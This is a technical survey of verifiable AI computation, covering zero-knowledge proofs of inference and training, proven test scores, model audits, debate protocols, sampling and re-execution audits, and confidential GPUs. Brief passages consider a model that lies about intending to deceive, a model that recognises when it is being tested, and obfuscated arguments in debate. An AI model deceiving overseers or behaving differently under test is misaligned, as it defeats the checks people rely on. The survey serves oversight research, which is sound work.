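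Recursion could shrink these proofs. A recursive prover would have to prove 4.2 million BLAKE3 compressions, down from 17.8 million before Solberg optimised the verifier. Solberg reports that the constraint proof takes 2.8 microseconds per compression, so the constraint proof would add about 12 seconds.

Earlier provers for large models were much slower. zkLLM, from 2024, introduced lookups for the non-linear functions and a dedicated proof for attention, and it hides the weights. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. At that ratio, it would take 1.4 to 2.2 hours to prove the 4,096 tokens that Sable proves in two minutes.

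Other systems, such as ZKTorch, aim to support many kinds of networks. ZKTorch translates a network into basic blocks with specialised proofs and merges those proofs. It supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices. Its merging method cuts proving time by up to a factor of six. Chen and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose prover could need hundreds of hours to prove a single run of Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

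DeepProve is an open-source tool that combines techniques from zkLLM and zkGPT. The *Bionetta* report, written by a competitor, found that DeepProve generated proofs faster than the older tool EZKL. It also found that the proofs could reach several megabytes even for small networks, and that DeepProve's rounded outputs differed noticeably from the original ones. Allen and colleagues call DeepProve early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary high-throughput serving. Jolt Atlas extends Jolt's lookup-based approach from processor instructions to operations on whole matrices, and targets classifiers and small language models.

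### How far this is from a frontier model

Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, is the largest model in these measurements. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but open-weight models with about a trillion parameters have existed since 2025. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, one GPU would need about an hour to prove a trillion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens. The weights alone would take up a terabyte at one byte each, so the prover would need many GPUs or would have to work in pieces, as zkComposer does.

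Many of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves less work in proving than in native execution. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth of what Qwen3-32B uses, but its proof takes 70% as long. Part of the difference follows from the formula for the matrix products. If each token goes to a tenth of the experts, an average expert processes about 410 of the 4,096 tokens, so the prover spreads the work of condensing that expert's weights over a tenth as many tokens.

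When a full proof would take too much computation, a provider may be able to use a weaker check. Allen and colleagues describe *statistical proofs of inference*, in which the provider commits to the weights and to every intermediate value of a run. The verifier picks an output value at random and follows a path back through the layers, checking a few values at each step. This adds only milliseconds to the provider's work. It can catch a provider who runs a different model and commits to the real values from that run, because almost all the intermediate values will differ. It is still an open problem whether the check can stop a provider who fabricates the values.

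### Is a hundredfold overhead fundamental?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that an overhead of 100 to 200 times is fundamental for neural inference, but the theorem behind this claim is much narrower. If the claim were true, better provers could reduce the overhead only slightly.

The theorem concerns interactive oracle proofs, the abstract protocols behind most hash-based SNARKs. The prover writes long messages, and the verifier reads only a few positions in them. The theorem bounds the total length of these messages for provers that run in polynomial time. Guo compares the length needed for one non-linear operation with that needed for one linear operation. This ratio does not directly measure how long proving takes compared with running the network.

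By the central lemma, proving n evaluations of a function requires a length of at least about n·C/log p, where C is the size of the smallest Boolean circuit for the function and p is the number of field elements. For ReLU, C is proportional to log p, so this minimum length is proportional to n, or a constant amount per ReLU.

The theorem, however, claims n·log p. The two agree if the lemma counts field elements and the theorem counts bits, since each field element has log₂ p bits. But Guo measures linear operations in field elements, and the factor of log p, which Guo sets at 128, disappears once both sides use the same unit. The bounds also leave out constant factors, so even a correct bound proportional to log p would not establish a minimum of 128.

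The proof sketch in the main text also has a gap. It assumes that a shorter proof exists, and to reach a contradiction it must turn that proof into a circuit for the function that is smaller than C. The argument only gives a circuit smaller than C·log p, which is not enough. The sharper bounds for softmax and GELU, another activation function, depend partly on two conjectures that Guo states openly.

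Methods used in existing systems also make it doubtful that 128 is the minimum. *Bionetta* works in a 254-bit field and reduces the number of constraints per activation from about 254 to about 32, though it also uses a shared lookup table. In small-field provers, log p for the data can be as low as 31.

Guo also applies the ratio to running time, estimating that a 10-second inference would take about 22 minutes with a proof. Taken as a lower limit on proving time, this estimate contradicts Solberg's ratio of 41 to 50, which implies 7 to 8 minutes for the same proof.

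Based on the theorem, Guo advises designing networks with fewer non-linear steps. This advice is sensible even without a lower bound. Other researchers do not seem to treat the overhead as fixed. Allen and colleagues' survey, published three months after the thesis, lists reducing proving latency by orders of magnitude as an open research question.

### Proofs of training

A *proof of training* shows that a developer obtained a set of weights by following a given procedure on given data. Each training step runs the network forwards on a batch of examples, works backwards to find how each weight affects the error, and adjusts the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass.

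Training also changes the weights at every step, so the prover can't reuse one commitment to them, as it can when proving inference. At the earlier illustrative figure of 4,300 processor cycles per committed value, committing to a billion new weights takes 24 minutes on one 3 GHz core. Large batches spread this work over many tokens, but the prover must still prove the non-linear steps for each token, in both the forward and backward passes.

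According to Allen and colleagues, Garg and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs of training and made early measurements of which parts account for most of the overhead. Kaizen (2024) then addressed deep networks and how to combine the proofs of many training steps. With recursion, the final proof need not grow with the number of steps.

More recent systems prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. The correction to an n × n matrix is the product of an n × r and an r × n matrix, where r is the *rank*. For n = 4,096 and rank 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This restriction cuts the number of constraints by about a factor of ten for typical transformer layers.

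| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Proving time for 10,000 steps | 47 hours | 87 hours |

The last row is the time per step multiplied by 10,000, assuming that one machine proves the steps one after another. The final proof for a whole run is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

Doubling the rank nearly doubles the proving time. If the time grows linearly with the rank, only 2.4 of the 16.8 seconds don't depend on it. That is surprising, because the passes through the unchanged weights make up almost all the native computation and are the same size at any rank. Either this system proves them very quickly or its proof covers only a small part of them. The time per step is therefore a poor estimate of how long it would take to prove a complete training step.

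*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the final model performs instead of proving the training steps. The prover commits to the final weights and shows that they reach a stated value of the training objective, such as the average prediction error, on a given set of public texts. This takes a forward pass over those texts, as in a proof of inference, so the prover's work doesn't depend on how long training lasted. But the proof doesn't show how the developer obtained the weights, so a model trained on forbidden data could also pass.

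Other systems prove specific properties instead. With ZkAudit, a developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later ask for any function of the committed data, such as a count of certain records, and get the result with a proof. Confidential-PROFITT proves that training followed a fairness rule, but only for decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks.

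Large training runs also use random choices and thousands of processors, which a simple step-by-step description can't capture. Allen and colleagues still consider it an open question which statements about such runs are both useful and feasible to prove.

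## What a proof can and cannot show about an AI system

A proof of correct computation covers a program, an input and an output. An overseer, such as a regulator or a cautious customer, usually wants to know something broader, for example whether an AI system is safe to use. Before anyone can prove a claim like that, somebody has to write it as a program, which gets harder as the claim gets broader:

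| Claim | What the program must contain | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| This model produced this answer | the network, with its weights fixed by a commitment | whether the answer is true |
| A safety filter checked the answer | the filter and the rule for blocking answers | whether the filter recognises harm |
| The model reached this test score | the network, every test question and the scoring rule | whether the test measures the right thing |
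| Training followed a stated rule | the training steps, or a check of the data | whether the rule leads to a safe model |
| The answer is correct or harmless | an exact definition of "correct" or "harmless" | whether the definition matches what people mean |

If a user asks a network whether it intends to deceive people and it outputs "no", a proof of inference shows that the committed weights produce "no" for that question. The proof gives no reason to believe the answer, because a lying model performs the same kind of arithmetic as an honest one.

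Allen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car's program processed a certain video and output a decision to drive on, but not that the program recognises a sign covered in snow or that the video came from the car's camera.

### Safety filters

A typical filter is a second, smaller network that scores an answer for harmfulness, combined with a rule such as "refuse if the score is above 0.8". The client already sees the answer, so the provider only has to prove the filter's computation, not the main model's. At the per-parameter rate Solberg measured for Qwen3-32B, proving a filter with one billion parameters would take about four seconds for 4,096 tokens.

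A user who wants a harmful answer will accept one without a proof. Requiring proofs therefore only has an effect if someone else inspects them or blocks answers that lack one.

### Test scores

To prove a test score, a developer commits to the weights, proves the model's output for every question, and proves that the scoring rule gives the reported result. South, Camuto and colleagues did this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) with EZKL, a tool that turns standard neural-network files into circuits. The weights stay secret, but every proof includes the same hash of them, which shows that the same model produced every answer.

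The table gives their figures for proving one output. The proving key is a file that the prover needs for every proof.

| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
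| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

nanoGPT needs 4.7 times as many constraints as the image generator but takes 20 times as long. Much of this comes from rounding, because EZKL's proving time depends on the next power of two. That turns 2.0 million constraints into 2.1 million for the image generator and 9.4 million into 16.8 million for nanoGPT, a ratio of eight. The rest may come from the 219 GB key, which few machines can hold in memory.

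At 46 minutes per token, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take one machine 32 days. Provers have since become much faster. At the speed Solberg reports, one GPU could run a model more than 100,000 times as large as this nanoGPT on 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each, and prove the computation, in about 34 hours. The developer also has to prove a score only once per model version, whereas proving individual answers adds work to every request.

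The scoring rule can be harder to prove than the model's answers. For a multiple-choice test, it only compares two letters. In HumanEval, a programming test that South and colleagues tried in part, the model writes code and the scoring rule runs it, so a proof of the score must also cover running that code. If a second model grades free-form answers, the developer would have to prove the grader's computation too, and the score would still include the grader's mistakes.

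Developers also have to decide how much to publish. If they release every output with its proof, outsiders can calculate other scores from the same data. They might find, for example, that a face-recognition system with a good average score works much better for white and male faces. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the model. A further proof can hide the outputs and reveal only the final score, but this takes more computation.

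South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For instance, the developer may have trained the model on the test questions. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a test secret and publishing only its hash.

A secret test doesn't help if the model can tell it's a test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved differently under test conditions. A proof that the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road would have been valid, even though its behavior differed.

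### Auditing a bank's credit model

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for audits in which a company proves facts about a model without revealing it. In their example, a bank shows an auditor that an approved model computed its credit scores from approved data. They measured these times on an Apple M4 Pro:

| Model | Parameters | Without proof | Proving time | Overhead (in time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
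| Logistic regression | 110 | 4.7 microseconds | 0.59 s | 126,000 |
| Small neural network | 7,800 | 6.7 microseconds | 0.73 s | 109,000 |
| MobileNet-v2, smallest version | 415,000 | not stated | 7.9 s | not stated |
| MobileNet-v2, largest version | 3.5 million | not stated | 7.8 s | not stated |

The overheads in the first two rows are high mainly because the models are tiny. The neural network has 71 times as many parameters as the logistic regression, but its proof takes only a quarter longer, so most of the proving time must go to work that doesn't depend on model size.

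The proving times for MobileNet-v2, an image classifier, are hard to believe. The largest version performs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest but takes no longer to prove. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute this to EZKL padding all the circuits to the same size. But padding to the next power of two at most doubles a circuit, so the smallest version should still have had a much smaller circuit than the largest.

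The MobileNet times also conflict with another test of EZKL. *DSperse* (Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 479 seconds for LeNet-5, an image classifier that performs only about 650,000 multiplications, compared with 1.8 billion for the largest MobileNet-v2. The computer in that test ran short of memory and had to use its disk, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Each MobileNet time also comes from a single run, so someone should repeat the MobileNet test before relying on its results.

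Rounding matters in an audit too, because the proof applies to a version of the model that calculates with integers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to 0.1%, which could change the decision for an applicant right at the cut-off. But the effect is often negligible. When Ivanov and colleagues compared the integer and original versions of LeNet-5 on 70 images, the two versions agreed on the category of every image.

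The most serious limitation is that the bank's proof covers only the model it committed to. It could use that model for audits and a different one for customers. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge results they have received. If the bank cannot prove that the approved model gives the same result for the same input, it fails the challenge. The bank could also keep a tamper-proof log of all its results, or use trusted hardware to show which model is running.

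In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists lying about the deployed model among the threats from companies that run AI systems. Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and finds none adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

Rules about training, like tests, are hard to define. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, ZkAudit can prove the result of a copyright check on a developer's training data, but someone must first define copying. A program that compares hashes, for example, finds exact copies but misses every paraphrase.

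### Proving only part of a model

A developer can save work by proving only the most important part of a model. Inference Labs, where Ivanov and colleagues work, develops DSperse, a tool for this purpose. DSperse cuts a network into *slices* of one or more consecutive layers and can prove any slice separately.

When LeNet-5 was divided into five slices, EZKL proved all five in 163 seconds, compared with 479 for the whole network, and peak memory fell from 32 GB to 20 GB. With the company's own prover, JSTprove, the time fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 seconds. Leaving slices out saves much more time, since EZKL proved the last slice alone in 2.6 seconds.

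DSperse doesn't prove that the output of one slice is the input of the next. A cheating prover could invent an input for the last slice that leads to the category it wants, and the proof for that slice would still be valid. Ivanov and colleagues suggest proving the part of a self-driving car's software that decides on emergency braking. That proof would offer little assurance if the part received a false list of obstacles.

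Sanjaya and colleagues showed that shared commitments can link the slices with little work. But they prove every slice, so they don't reduce the work by leaving some out.

Partial proving gives a full guarantee if the unproven layers are public and the client runs them. Suppose only the middle layers are secret. The client computes the first layers, sends the result to the provider, receives the middle layers' output with a proof, and computes the remaining layers. This works well if the secret part is small, but the client needs enough computing power to run all the other layers.

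### Answers that anyone can check

For some questions, the client can check the answer directly without knowing how the provider found it. Solving 10,000 linear equations with 10,000 unknowns by the standard method takes about 330 billion multiplications. Checking a solution by substituting it into the equations takes 100 million. If every equation holds, the solution is right, even if it came from a faulty program or a guess. The provider does no extra work, as with Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

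Other answers need a *certificate*, additional data that makes them easy to check. Suppose a company earns 3 per unit of one product and 2 per unit of another. It can make at most 4 units in total (x + y ≤ 4) and at most 3 of the first (x ≤ 3). An optimisation program returns x = 3 and y = 1 as the most profitable plan, with a profit of 11. It is easy to check that the plan earns 11, but this doesn't rule out a better plan.

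The certificate consists of two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Adding the limits with these weights gives

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, or 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 11. Common solvers compute these multipliers anyway, so the certificate adds almost no work.

Certifying that a problem has no solution can be much harder than certifying that it has one. The solver may have to record every possibility it ruled out, and for some problems this record grows exponentially with problem size. The certificate for one mathematical colouring problem, known as Schur number five, takes up two petabytes.

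Mathematical proofs can serve as certificates too. In Lean, the language of the Ethereum Foundation's proof contest, a small program checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. It accepts a correct proof from anyone, including an untrusted AI system. Without Lean, people have to check the proof themselves. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), for example, has an appendix with some proofs that researchers produced using the AI model Claude Fable 5.1, then verified and refined themselves.

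Lean checks only the statement someone has written in its language. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it covers everything that matters.

With Lean, most of the extra work is finding and writing the proof. Suppose that each of a model's attempts at a proof takes as much computation as its original answer and succeeds 2% of the time. The model then needs 50 attempts on average, so the overhead is about 50. That is close to Solberg's ratio for proofs of inference, but a Lean proof shows that the answer is correct, while a proof of inference shows only where it came from. However, an honest provider can always produce a proof of inference, whereas the model may never find a Lean proof.

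### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training models to prove their own answers correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes these *self-proving models* as networks that give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that the answer is correct.

For example, a model might output 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the numbers 4 and −5 as evidence. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4·252 − 5·198, which is 18, so no common divisor is greater than 18.

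Soundness holds even against a malicious model. The model's ability to prove correct answers is guaranteed only on average, because it depends on training. A well-trained model succeeds on most inputs like those it was trained on. If it fails, the client gets no verified answer, but soundness still protects against accepting a wrong one.

Self-proving models avoid the overhead of proving every matrix product in the network, but they need additional training and must generate the evidence along with each answer. They also work only for problems that already have an interactive proof, which excludes most of what people ask language models.

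### Debates about questions that need human judgement

A SNARK cannot cover a step in which a person makes a judgement, because nobody can write an equation for "an experienced lawyer would consider this clause fair". For such steps, some AI safety researchers want to use two competing models. One defends an answer, the other looks for mistakes, and a person decides only the point in dispute.

In the original 2018 theory of debate, the honest model might need exponentially many steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest model needs only slightly more work than solving the problem itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

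In one protocol, model A writes out its entire reasoning, model B disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest B can find a mistake in A's reasoning by going through the steps, and B has no valid objection if the reasoning is correct.

The next table shows how the work grows in three settings, ignoring constant factors. In all three, the judge may question separate copies of each model, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers. T is the number of steps in the reasoning, and K is explained below.

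| Setting | Honest side's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| People always judge a step the same way | T log T | constant |
| The same, but A proposes its own solution and argues for it | T | constant |
| Judgements vary from person to person | K² · T log T | K² |

For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. In the second row, T includes only the steps needed to check the solution, so the work of finding it is additional.

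In the third setting, A has to predict how people would judge each step. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, A reviews studies on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to its prediction.

K measures how much small shifts in such judgements can change the final result. If K is 1, a shift of one percentage point in every judgement changes the probability of the final answer by less than one point.

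The number of human judgements in this setting is constant as long as K is, but it is large. The published protocol requires 192·d²·log 100 judgements of the disputed step, where d = 150K. For K = 1, this is about 20 million (with the natural logarithm). So many are needed because the protocol has to measure people's opinion to within 1/600. It guarantees only that the judge accepts a correct claim with a probability of at least 60% and a false one with at most 40%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt. The result shows how the work grows, but a practical system would have to use much rougher measurements.

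The theorems also depend on several assumptions:

- Both models can predict human judgements accurately.
- People could in principle have verified the complete reasoning by reading all of it carefully.
- The human judgements are themselves reliable.

The second assumption excludes reasoning that only an AI system could follow. Without it, a dishonest model may be able to quickly build an argument whose flaw would take the honest model exponentially long to find. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

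Debate also takes more computing power in everyday use. No person takes part at that stage, and the user trusts A's answer unless B objects, so the provider has to run both models for every answer.

### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. They designed protocols with a single prover for computations that are *robust*, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human judgements doesn't change the result. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements that the prover reports. If more than 1% of them are false, a sample of 300 has at most about a 5% chance of including no false ones.

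Robustness is a strong condition. Both papers use contracts as an example, but contracts often don't meet it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that led to losses of millions of dollars. If a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, one false judgement can change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each point and going by the majority. But with 10,000 clauses and five people per clause, a cheating prover has to change only 3 of 50,000 judgements to hide one bad clause. A random sample would have to include a large share of the judgements to find them. In a debate, an honest opponent would point to the bad clause.

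Chen and colleagues also cover computations that look up facts in a large database. They treat the database as a polynomial, as Thaler's protocol does with a matrix, so the verifier needs the polynomial's value at only one point. But computing that value generally requires processing the whole database, so the verifier needs someone it trusts to do it.

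## What a proof requirement would cost competing AI developers

Suppose a country required AI developers to attach a proof of inference to every answer they sell. Developers there would pay for the extra computing, and their customers would wait for the proofs. A rival abroad could sell the same answers sooner and at a lower price. Customers would switch to the rival, and the developers bound by the rule would lobby against it, move their servers or quietly break it.

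This argument assumes that proofs make the service much more expensive, that rivals can avoid them, and that customers won't pay extra for them.

If computing accounts for 30% of a chat service's running costs, proving every answer would raise the total cost about 470-fold at the overhead of 1,560 measured for GPT-2. At Solberg's ratio of about 45, the total would still rise more than 14-fold, and a three-second computation would take over two minutes to prove.

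A high overhead doesn't always make proving slow. The smallest credit model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested had an overhead of 126,000, but proving took only 0.6 seconds per loan application.

Some published estimates also exaggerate the burden. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. These figures come from multiplying the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, but the prover can reuse its commitment and prove all the tokens together.

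Customers have reasons to want some kind of check. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in tool use. Anthropic also disclosed a bug that had degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed. But customers might not pay for a proof, because cheaper checks can find the same faults.

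### A rule that binds every developer

A government can require proofs from everyone who sells in its market, including foreign companies, so that no seller gains an advantage by skipping them. Prices still rise for everyone, and developers with spare computing capacity cope better than those without.

Such a rule is also hard to apply to everyone. Ansari points out that a user in one country may send a request to a provider based in a second, which runs it on a third country's chips in a fourth country's data centre. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers have no provider.

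A proof requirement would also be a new kind of obligation. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three use training compute to decide which models need more oversight, and none places an obligation on inference.

### Fewer proofs, or later ones

A developer could prove only high-stakes outputs. If it proves a share α of its outputs at overhead k, its computing cost is multiplied by

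1 + αk.

If only high-stakes outputs need proofs, and one output in 100,000 is high-stakes, an overhead of 1,560 raises the computing cost by only 1.6%. The difficulty is deciding which outputs are high-stakes, because a developer who decides alone can label a dangerous output harmless. A filter could decide instead, but the developer would have to prove the filter's computation for every output. If the filter uses a thousandth of the main model's computation, these proofs add 156% to the computing cost at an overhead of 1,560 and 4.5% at an overhead of 45.

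Developers could also deliver the answer immediately and prove it later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) tests this for a simpler task, proving that a customer's bill is correct. Moving the proofs to a later audit cut the time the protocol added to eight language model calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

Customers no longer have to wait for the proof, but the developer still has to compute it. If the developer sets aside as much hardware for proving as for answering, one day's answers take 45 days to prove at an overhead of 45, and more than four years at 1,560. If an AI agent has already transferred money, a late proof can't undo the transfer and can only help establish who is responsible.

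### The price of random sampling

Random sampling avoids the problem of deciding which outputs matter. The developer has to be ready to prove any output, but the overseer asks for proofs of only a few.

If a cheating developer produces m false outputs, the chance that none of them is sampled is (1 − α)^m. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/α. The table applies this to three overheads, the last of which is hypothetical.

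| Overhead k | Computing cost with 1% proved | Share proved for a 10% surcharge | False outputs for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 | 16.6 times | 1 in 15,600 | 47,000 |
| 45 | 1.45 times | 1 in 450 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 1.1 times | 1 in 100 | 300 |

For a service that answers a billion requests a day, 47,000 is a small number. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of those requests, the sample would almost certainly include some of the ten million false outputs produced each day. But a developer who wants to hide a single dangerous output has only a 1 in 15,600 chance of having to prove it.

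The overseer could instead ask every developer for the same number of proofs. If 0.1% of outputs are false, 3,000 proofs have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If proving an output takes 1,560 times as much computing as producing it, making 3,000 proofs a day would add about 0.5% to the computing cost of the billion-request service. The computing cost of a start-up with 100,000 requests a day would rise to almost 48 times its current level. Requiring proofs for the same share of every developer's outputs is fairer to the start-up, but at 1 in 15,600 the start-up would make only six proofs a day, and the overseer would need more than a year to collect 3,000.

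Penalties can make up for a low sampling rate. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual condition that the expected penalty must exceed the expected gain from cheating. If a cheaper model saves one cent per answer and the overseer checks 1 in 15,600, a fine of just over $156 for each false answer caught is enough. If a single false output is worth $10 million to the developer, the fine would have to be more than $156 billion. Sampling can therefore deter a provider from substituting a cheaper model on ordinary answers, but it is a poor defence against rare, valuable deception.

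### Why the developer has to commit first

Sampling works only if the developer has fixed all its outputs before anyone knows which ones it must prove. If it knew the sample in advance, it could run the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If it could still edit its records afterwards, it could delete a false output or claim that a different version of the model had produced it.

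A daily audit could work like this:

1. For every request, the developer records the input, the output, the random seed and the hash of the weights. It combines the day's records in a Merkle tree.
2. It publishes the root of the tree and sends each client the hashes that link the client's own record to the root.
3. A public source of randomness, which nobody could have predicted before the root appeared, selects the sample.
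4. The developer proves the selected outputs. A missing proof counts as a false output.

The hashes that clients receive prevent the developer from omitting false outputs from the tree. They don't help with outputs that the developer uses internally, because no outside client would notice if one were missing.

Committing takes very little computation. A million records need about two million hashes, plus the hashing of the texts themselves. At the illustrative 500 cycles per hash, the two million hashes take one processor core a third of a second.

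### Sampling schemes that researchers have proposed

Chan and colleagues at the company DGrid AI combine sampling with trusted hardware. A protected GPU produces every answer, and cryptographic proofs for about 1% of answers guard against flaws in that protection. Based on simulations, they report an average delay of 0.8 seconds, compared with more than 1,200 seconds for proving every answer from a model with 7 billion parameters.

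These figures are inconsistent. Under the formula used for them, the average delay is the time on the protected GPU plus 1% of the proving time, which comes to over 12 seconds. If the GPU takes half a second, the average would be 0.8 seconds only if a proof took 30 seconds. Users would not have to wait for the proofs, but the provider would still have to pay for an average of 12 seconds of proving per answer.

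The algorithm also samples less than 1% of answers, because it selects 1% of *batches* and checks one answer in each. With batches of 100, it checks one answer in 10,000, which reduces the computation needed but makes cheating much harder to catch.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) uses a statistical test instead of proving that the output is exactly right. The provider commits to a high-precision version of its model. With each answer, it also returns a commitment to the scores that the model gave to the possible next tokens. An auditor poses as a customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer. The provider must then rerun the request on the high-precision model with the same output tokens and show how far the two sets of scores differ. Using a different model causes much larger differences than rounding does.

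Guo and colleagues calculate that about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting a provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests, if the test detects only 1% of the false answers. If the test detected every false answer, 29 audits would be enough. In their experiments, the test detected 1.3–10.3% of answers from a model with less precise numbers, and 42–99% of answers from a smaller model.

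The practical procedure is slower because it allows up to three suspicious answers a day to avoid accusing an honest provider. With 3,000 audits a day, it has only about a 35% chance of catching the same dishonest provider on any one day, and it takes a week to reach 95%. If the provider cheats on 0.1% of requests, 300,000 audits are needed even by the simple calculation.

An honest provider loses only 0.3–1.0% of its throughput, but it must also store about 1 KB per token until the deadline for requesting an audit has passed. A provider that generates a billion 500-token answers a day would need 500 terabytes of storage for each day before the deadline.

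The prototype runs the audit inside a protected area of an Intel processor, although the paper presents the method as working without trusted hardware. Running the audit there takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the method as attaching a full zero-knowledge proof to every sampled answer, but the prototype doesn't do this either.

### Running the model again

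An auditor who has the weights can check a computation by repeating it, but language models rarely give exactly the same output twice. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the token with the highest score.

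Token-DiFR checks each token separately. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the one with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, they add the same noise.

For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 5.0 and "no" a score of 4.8, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 5.1 and 5.2, so the model outputs "no". The auditor's GPU rounds differently and gets 5.12 and 5.19, so it also outputs "no". If the provider had reported "yes", the auditor's total for that word would be only 0.07 below the highest, which rounding could explain. A word with a total of 2.0 would fall 3.19 below the highest, a gap too large to be rounding.

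More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the correct model from one with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect, such as a slightly higher *temperature* (the setting that controls how much noise the model adds) when the auditor had to allow for two types of GPU. The provider must also commit to the seed in advance, because otherwise it could try many seeds and pick the output it likes best.

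An auditor can check answers by repeating them on similar hardware, which costs the provider nothing extra. The auditor can process the finished text all at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token. Repeating every answer would therefore add about 20–33% to the total computing cost, and repeating a tenth of them would add 2–3%. For a 10% surcharge, the auditor could check 30–50% of all answers, compared with 1 in 15,600 using proofs with an overhead of 1,560 times the original computation.

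### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

A provider can also send a short fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate values inside the network. The auditor runs the same text through the model and compares the fingerprints. Activation-DiFR, a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, creates each fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, which compresses them to a few numbers. With this method, an auditor can detect weights rounded to 4 bits from only two output tokens. Fingerprinting methods typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token, and Activation-DiFR needs 25–75% less data than earlier ones.

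But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write any answer, run the approved model over it and send the fingerprint, which would match. Token-DiFR catches this because the approved model would not have generated those words with the agreed seed. The auditor also needs the model's weights for both methods.

### GPUs with confidential computing

*Confidential computing* protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The hardware encrypts the data and signs a hash of the software loaded at startup. A client can check this signature against the manufacturer's keys. If that software also checks the hash of the model's weights, the client learns which model is running without seeing the weights.

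Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on a single GPU. Throughput fell by 15% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one, so each token took 18% and 21% more machine time. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first token. Most of the waiting was probably time in a queue, because this test sent the smaller model 10 requests a second and the same setup completed only about 1.5 a second in another test.

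*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. With standard software, the overhead for inference was 30–40%.

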